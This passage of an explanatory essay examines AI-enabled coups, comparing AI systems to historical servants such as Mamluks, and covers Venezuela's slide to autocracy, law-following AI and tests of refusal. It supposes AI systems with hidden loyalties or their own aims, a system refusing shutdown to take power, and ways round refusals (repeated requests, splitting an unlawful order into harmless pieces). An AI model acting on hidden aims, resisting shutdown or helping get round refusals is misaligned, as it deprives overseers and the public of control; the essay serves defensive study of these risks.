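| Ease of dismissal | Slow, and requires a legislature, a court or an election | Simple in law but physically dangerous | Simple in law, but somebody else has to do the work |
| What it captures about AI | People tend to obey whatever comes through official channels | Training by a master, status as property, and the threat of replacement | Selecting, ranking and drafting for someone else to sign |
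| What it misses about AI | AI systems have no mandate and no right to a hearing | Most AI systems have no weapons and no comrades | One model can work in every department at once, and may have no ambitions |

The most useful comparison depends on the AI system's job. A procurement system that ranks bids is in a similar position to a Ming secretary. A system that directs armed drones is closer to a Mamluk regiment, and the first question is who could stop it if it refused an order. The comparison with a president is most useful when an organization has told its staff to treat an AI system's instructions as binding, because staff may then follow improper instructions by default.

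### The servants nobody remembers

The Mamluks and Zhao Gao are famous because of what they did to their rulers. Servants who did their jobs and retired left much less to write about, so choosing examples from the famous cases makes servants look more dangerous than they were.

Lev describes other rulers of al-Salih Ayyub's dynasty who owned slave-soldiers, with mixed results. His father, al-Kamil, exiled a group of commanders who had plotted against him and gave their land to his own Mamluks. When one of al-Kamil's brothers died in 1227, the brother's Mamluks joined al-Kamil in return for money, grain and property. But a corps that had belonged to another brother helped overthrow the sultan of Egypt in 1240, and the plotters then invited al-Salih Ayyub to replace him. None of these earlier corps took the throne for itself.

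Rulers also knew that such soldiers could be dangerous. In 1230 al-Kamil heard that his son and heir, al-Salih Ayyub, had bought a large number of Mamluks, a thousand by one account. He suspected a plot to seize the country and removed al-Salih from the succession. He feared an ambitious prince with a private army, rather than the army acting for itself.

Historians' selection of cases can distort how often slave-soldiers seem to overthrow their rulers. Suppose 100 rulers keep slave-soldiers, and the soldiers overthrow five of them. If historians write about all five but only five of the other 95, half of the rulers in the books will have been overthrown, although the true share is 5 percent. Estimating the true share would require a list of every ruler who kept slave-soldiers, including those whose soldiers never overthrew them.

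Histories may understate or overstate how often chancellors held the real power. A minister who quietly made the decisions might leave no trace, because the documents would carry the emperor's approval. But later writers may have exaggerated the power of ministers and eunuchs to explain why a dynasty failed. The passages Niu quotes about the Tang and the Ming come from histories completed in 1060 and 1739, each after the dynasty had fallen.

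These stories show how a servant might gain power, but not how likely that is. We would learn more by comparing servants who rebelled with similar ones who did not. Al-Kamil rewarded his Mamluks with other men's land, while Turanshah threatened his father's Mamluks and broke his promise to their leader. How the rulers treated their Mamluks may explain more than anything about Mamluks in general, though two rulers are far too few to establish this.

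An agency that uses AI has a better chance of avoiding this bias, because it can keep records of uneventful work as well as failures. If it finds three cases in which a system left out evidence against its own recommendation, it needs to know whether those came from 300 files or 3 million, and how many of the remaining files anyone checked.

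## What happens if an elected leader and an AI system act together?

An elected leader and an AI system could each supply what the other lacks. The leader has a mandate, legal standing and followers, but may struggle to find enough people to carry out unlawful orders, because officials can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI system has no accepted claim to rule, but it could do some of those officials' work without refusing, resigning or going to the press. In late 2026 a leader would still need a great many people, especially to use force, but that need shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. If the two did take power together, the leader might not be the one who ends up holding it.

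An AI system that acts with an elected leader may be obeying the leader, which makes the attempt an AI-enabled coup, or it may have its own aims and help because it benefits too. Outsiders might not be able to tell which is happening until the leader and the system disagree. A system with its own aims would have good reason to want the leader as a partner, because the leader could give it valid orders, money and soldiers, and it wouldn't have to win over anyone else.

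### How a leader could use AI

The most detailed account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI staff loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. They wrote that all three would require much more capable AI than existed then.

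A president's most direct route to a self-coup is to have AI staff openly put the president's orders first. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson says a president could argue that military drones have never checked whether orders are legal, and that a robot army should obey the president as commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but isn't confident that the text forbids it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.

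A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an institution while favouring one person. Davidson sees this mainly as a risk from the heads of AI companies. A president who can demand loyalty openly has less need for a secret loyalty that someone might discover.

A leader with exclusive access would have better advice on strategy, law and persuasion than any opponent, and better tools for breaking into military computers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* links this kind of hacking to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Davidson thinks it is unclear whether exclusive access would be enough on its own. He expects a leader would mostly use it to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and civil service.

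A president would first have to get access to the most advanced AI systems from a company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. This would give a company's leaders an advantage over a president, although the president has an army and a mandate from voters.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates a roughly 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 percent for a coup without AI. These are personal judgements that the historical record can't settle, because no past leader could replace an army with machines.

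### The people Venezuela's leaders needed

Davidson's main example of a gradual takeover is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. By 2020 it was widely considered authoritarian. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that one method was to set up a new legislative body of doubtful legality and pressure judges into accepting it. Chávez used a new assembly to override congress in 1999, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, did much the same in 2017.

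The process took so long partly because it depended on many people, some of whom refused to help. In April 2002 military officers detained Chávez for two days, until loyal soldiers and crowds of supporters brought him back. That winter a strike nearly shut down the state oil company, and he dismissed about 18,000 of its employees. In December 2007 voters rejected his plan to amend 69 articles of the constitution. He accepted the result but warned the opposition that "we are made for a long battle" (Suárez 2026, *Hugo Chávez and the Legalization of Dictatorship in Venezuela*). Fourteen months later, voters approved a shorter proposal that abolished term limits.

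After Chávez died in 2013, the government relied more on force. The political scientist Corrales dates the transition to full autocracy from that year. More than 120 people died in the 2017 protests, and in 2019 the army stayed loyal to Maduro when over 50 countries recognized Juan Guaidó as interim president, according to Small Wars Journal (2025).

The table lists some of the people the two presidents relied on. The last column is an inference from what AI systems can do now.

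| Who helped | What they did | Could AI replace them in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Elected Chávez and let him run again without limit | No. AI can write campaign messages, but people cast the votes |
| Judges | Accepted the new assemblies | No. AI can draft a ruling, but a judge has to issue it |
| Oil workers | Kept the state's main source of income running | Partly. AI can plan and monitor production, but people repair the pumps |
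| Clerks and officials | Identified opponents and denied them jobs | Largely. Most of this work is reading, sorting and drafting |
| Soldiers, police and armed civilian groups | Suppressed protests | Mostly not. Drones can watch and attack, but people make arrests and guard buildings |

Clerks' work is the easiest for an AI system to take over. In 2004 a pro-government legislator published the names of people who had signed a petition to recall Chávez, and some officials used the list to keep signers out of public jobs. Checking millions of people by hand takes a large staff, and a sympathetic clerk can deliberately lose a file. An AI system could check every applicant in an afternoon. Forethought argues that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, so cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents.

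Davidson argues that the big change comes only when AI can fully replace people, because until then a leader still relies on whoever works alongside the AI. But partial replacement could matter more than he allows. Suppose an agency has 1,000 officials, and 100 of them would carry out an unlawful order. The order fails if the job needs all 1,000, but if AI does nine-tenths of the work, those 100 are enough, and the leader only has to identify them and move the others elsewhere. A smaller group is also less likely to leak.

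No amount of AI labour would speed up some of the other steps. Amending the US Constitution normally takes the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and only about a third of the Senate faces election every two years. Davidson admits that this would be slow even for a leader with superb AI advice. He therefore worries about shortcuts like Venezuela's, where the leader needs a few judges to give in instead of having to win over millions of voters.

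### Rivals with AI of their own

A leader's opponents would have AI too. Legislators could use it to spot a dangerous clause in a long bill, and journalists to trace orders through thousands of documents. In an interview hosted by Qureshi, Hadshar gave a similar reason for wanting several branches of government to have access to the best systems.

Having its own AI system helps a legislature much more in a contest of arguments than in a contest of force. The legislature can ask the system for advice but can't install it on the army's robots because, as Davidson points out, the government owns the hardware and chooses the software. Similarly, if an agency has legal power to pay salaries or issue permits, an outside system can criticize its decisions but can't make them.

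Opponents may also lose access to AI systems when they need it most. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, though unrelated to a coup, shows that an executive can affect what its rivals can use. A legislature would be safer running models on its own computers.

Forethought hopes that suppliers' terms can restrain a government, which can't change those terms by itself. But when Anthropic wouldn't drop its last bans in a dispute with the Pentagon, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. One company's terms restrain a government only if no acceptable supplier offers looser ones. Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Those rules would still apply if the government changed suppliers, provided someone outside the executive could enforce them.

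### AI systems that obey the law

AI staff might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings be loyal to their principals only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals whenever they expect to get away with it.

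An AI henchman may still behave well most of the time, since it has a reason to avoid causing damage that its principal would have to pay for. But legal immunities often protect governments and their officials from such claims, so liability is a weaker deterrent in government, where a lawless system would be most dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to be required to show that a system follows the law before they use it.

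The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI systems without giving them any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spain's category of entities without legal personality as a precedent. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that systems obey the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which covers wrongful harm to others. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they leave open how much legal risk a system may take.

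Davidson thinks AI could eventually make an army more resistant to coups than human soldiers do, because developers can shape and test a system far more thoroughly than an army can shape and test a recruit. AI may also have an advantage because officers facing a self-coup tend to obey if they expect their colleagues to. A system that considered only whether an order was lawful wouldn't need to guess who was winning, so a false broadcast announcing victory wouldn't affect it.

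### Who decides what the law requires?

Such a system needs some way to tell what is lawful, but in a self-coup that is usually in dispute. On 29 March 2017, Venezuela's Supreme Court announced that it would take over the powers of the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Luisa Ortega, the attorney general and until then an ally of the government, called this a break in the constitutional order. The court withdrew most of its ruling within days, and in August Maduro's new assembly dismissed Ortega.

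Suppose law-following AI systems had been running the National Assembly's payroll and door locks that week. If they treated the highest court as the final authority, they would have locked the legislators out. If they interpreted the constitution themselves, they might have refused, but then machines would have overruled a supreme court. Even if that looked heroic in this case, it might look alarming in another, especially if the machines had misread the law or their supplier had influenced their interpretation.

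They could also have stopped work until the institutions agreed, but stopping favors whoever can act without them. Davidson estimates that a leader might succeed with as little as 10 percent of an automated army if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

A better default might be for the AI system to keep doing what everyone accepted as lawful the day before, and to report the conflicting orders to both sides. The legislators would then keep their pay and passes during the dispute. This rule is an inference, not part of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal. It would work best against a sudden move like the court's, and would do little against executive aggrandizement, because people come to accept each change before the next one is made.

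An AI system that obeys the law is a weak defence against a leader who can change the law. Such a system would have helped Chávez prepare the 2009 referendum on term limits, and it would have been right to, because voters were entitled to decide. It might also have looked for loopholes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a warning that an AI told to maximize profit legally could find tricks that no human would notice. A leader could similarly tell an AI to gain as much power as the law allows.

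*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that rules about interpretation might guide systems to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. But the spirit of a law is harder to determine than its letter, so the system would have to use more judgement, and people would have to trust that judgement. The question is far from settled. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to present a consensus.

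### Would current models refuse?

The 2026 evidence on refusal is mixed. As far as investigators could tell, none of OpenAI's agents reported the July attack on Hugging Face to a human, which gives little reason to hope that AI staff would report a coup. However, nobody had told those agents to watch for such an attack, and breaking into a company's computers is very different from closing a legislature. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, models varied widely in how well they obeyed a plain ban.

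A more direct test would give a model pairs of orders that differ only in whether they are lawful. In one version, an official asks it to suspend legislators' building passes because police have confirmed a bomb threat. In the other, the official gives the same order because the legislators are about to vote on impeachment. The model should carry out only the first order, because a model that refuses both is useless to a government and an official could use one that obeys both to block the vote.

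The test would also need to split the second order into harmless-looking pieces. One copy of the model might list the passes, another write the code to suspend them, and a third run it. Forethought warns that such misuse may become visible only across many sessions, so it recommends that AI companies keep and review logs as well as train models to refuse.

A leader can also repeat a request after an AI system refuses it. If a model refuses an unlawful request 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, a leader who tries 200 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one copy to comply (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A human officer who refuses an order remembers it and may warn others, but a copy may keep no memory of the request once the session ends. A log of requests could alert others instead, but only if someone outside the leader's control reads it.

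The tested model must also be the one in use. According to Forethought, AI companies' own staff can use versions with few safeguards, and a powerful leader might demand one on national security grounds. Good test results for the public version would then be weak evidence of how the leader's copy would behave.

### Who would rule afterwards?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligent AI, as a separate risk from AI takeover. But human takeover could lead to AI takeover. A president would be foolish to put an AI system in charge of an army knowing that it had its own aims, but a president who wrongly believed it was obedient might do so, stage a successful coup, and later lose power to the system. Davidson considers this quite possible, since many people worried about AI takeover also expect a system that only appears obedient.

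Nobody would know who was really in charge until the leader and the system disagreed. Suppose the leader orders the system to train its replacement and then shut down. If the system complies, the leader is in charge, at least for now. If it refuses and nobody can force it, the system is in charge. If it obeys only until its supplier sends an update, the supplier is in charge.

The balance of power would probably shift from the leader to the AI system after the takeover. Davidson describes political legitimacy, economic power and AI labour as ingredients that strengthen one another. Before a takeover, the leader's legitimacy is hard to replace, since soldiers and officials obey the orders because they come from a president. Once machines do most of the work and nobody can object, a mandate matters much less and control of the machines matters more. Pakistan's president was in a similar position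 in 1958, once his army chief no longer needed him.

The supplier's power would depend on where its models run. A company can change a model on its own servers at any time, but it can't access one that runs on the army's computers, as Anthropic found with Claude at the Pentagon. Its influence there comes only from what it trained into the model and from the army's need for newer ones. The leader could also threaten to arrest the company's executives, but that threat works only while the police don't depend on the company's systems.

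A cautious leader might guard against betrayal by having a second AI system, from another company, audit the first. Davidson recommends such independent checks to protect society, and they could protect a usurper just as well. But the second system might itself refuse an unlawful order or expose the plan, and the leader would also need another supplier's cooperation. Without a second system, the leader would depend completely on the first.

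Even a leader who managed all this would eventually die. When a dictator dies, the surviving officials usually have to agree on a successor, which gives them a chance to change course. Forethought warns that AI systems could instead keep pursuing a coup leader's goals far into the future. Either the systems themselves or whoever could retrain them would still have to decide what those goals meant in situations the leader had never considered.
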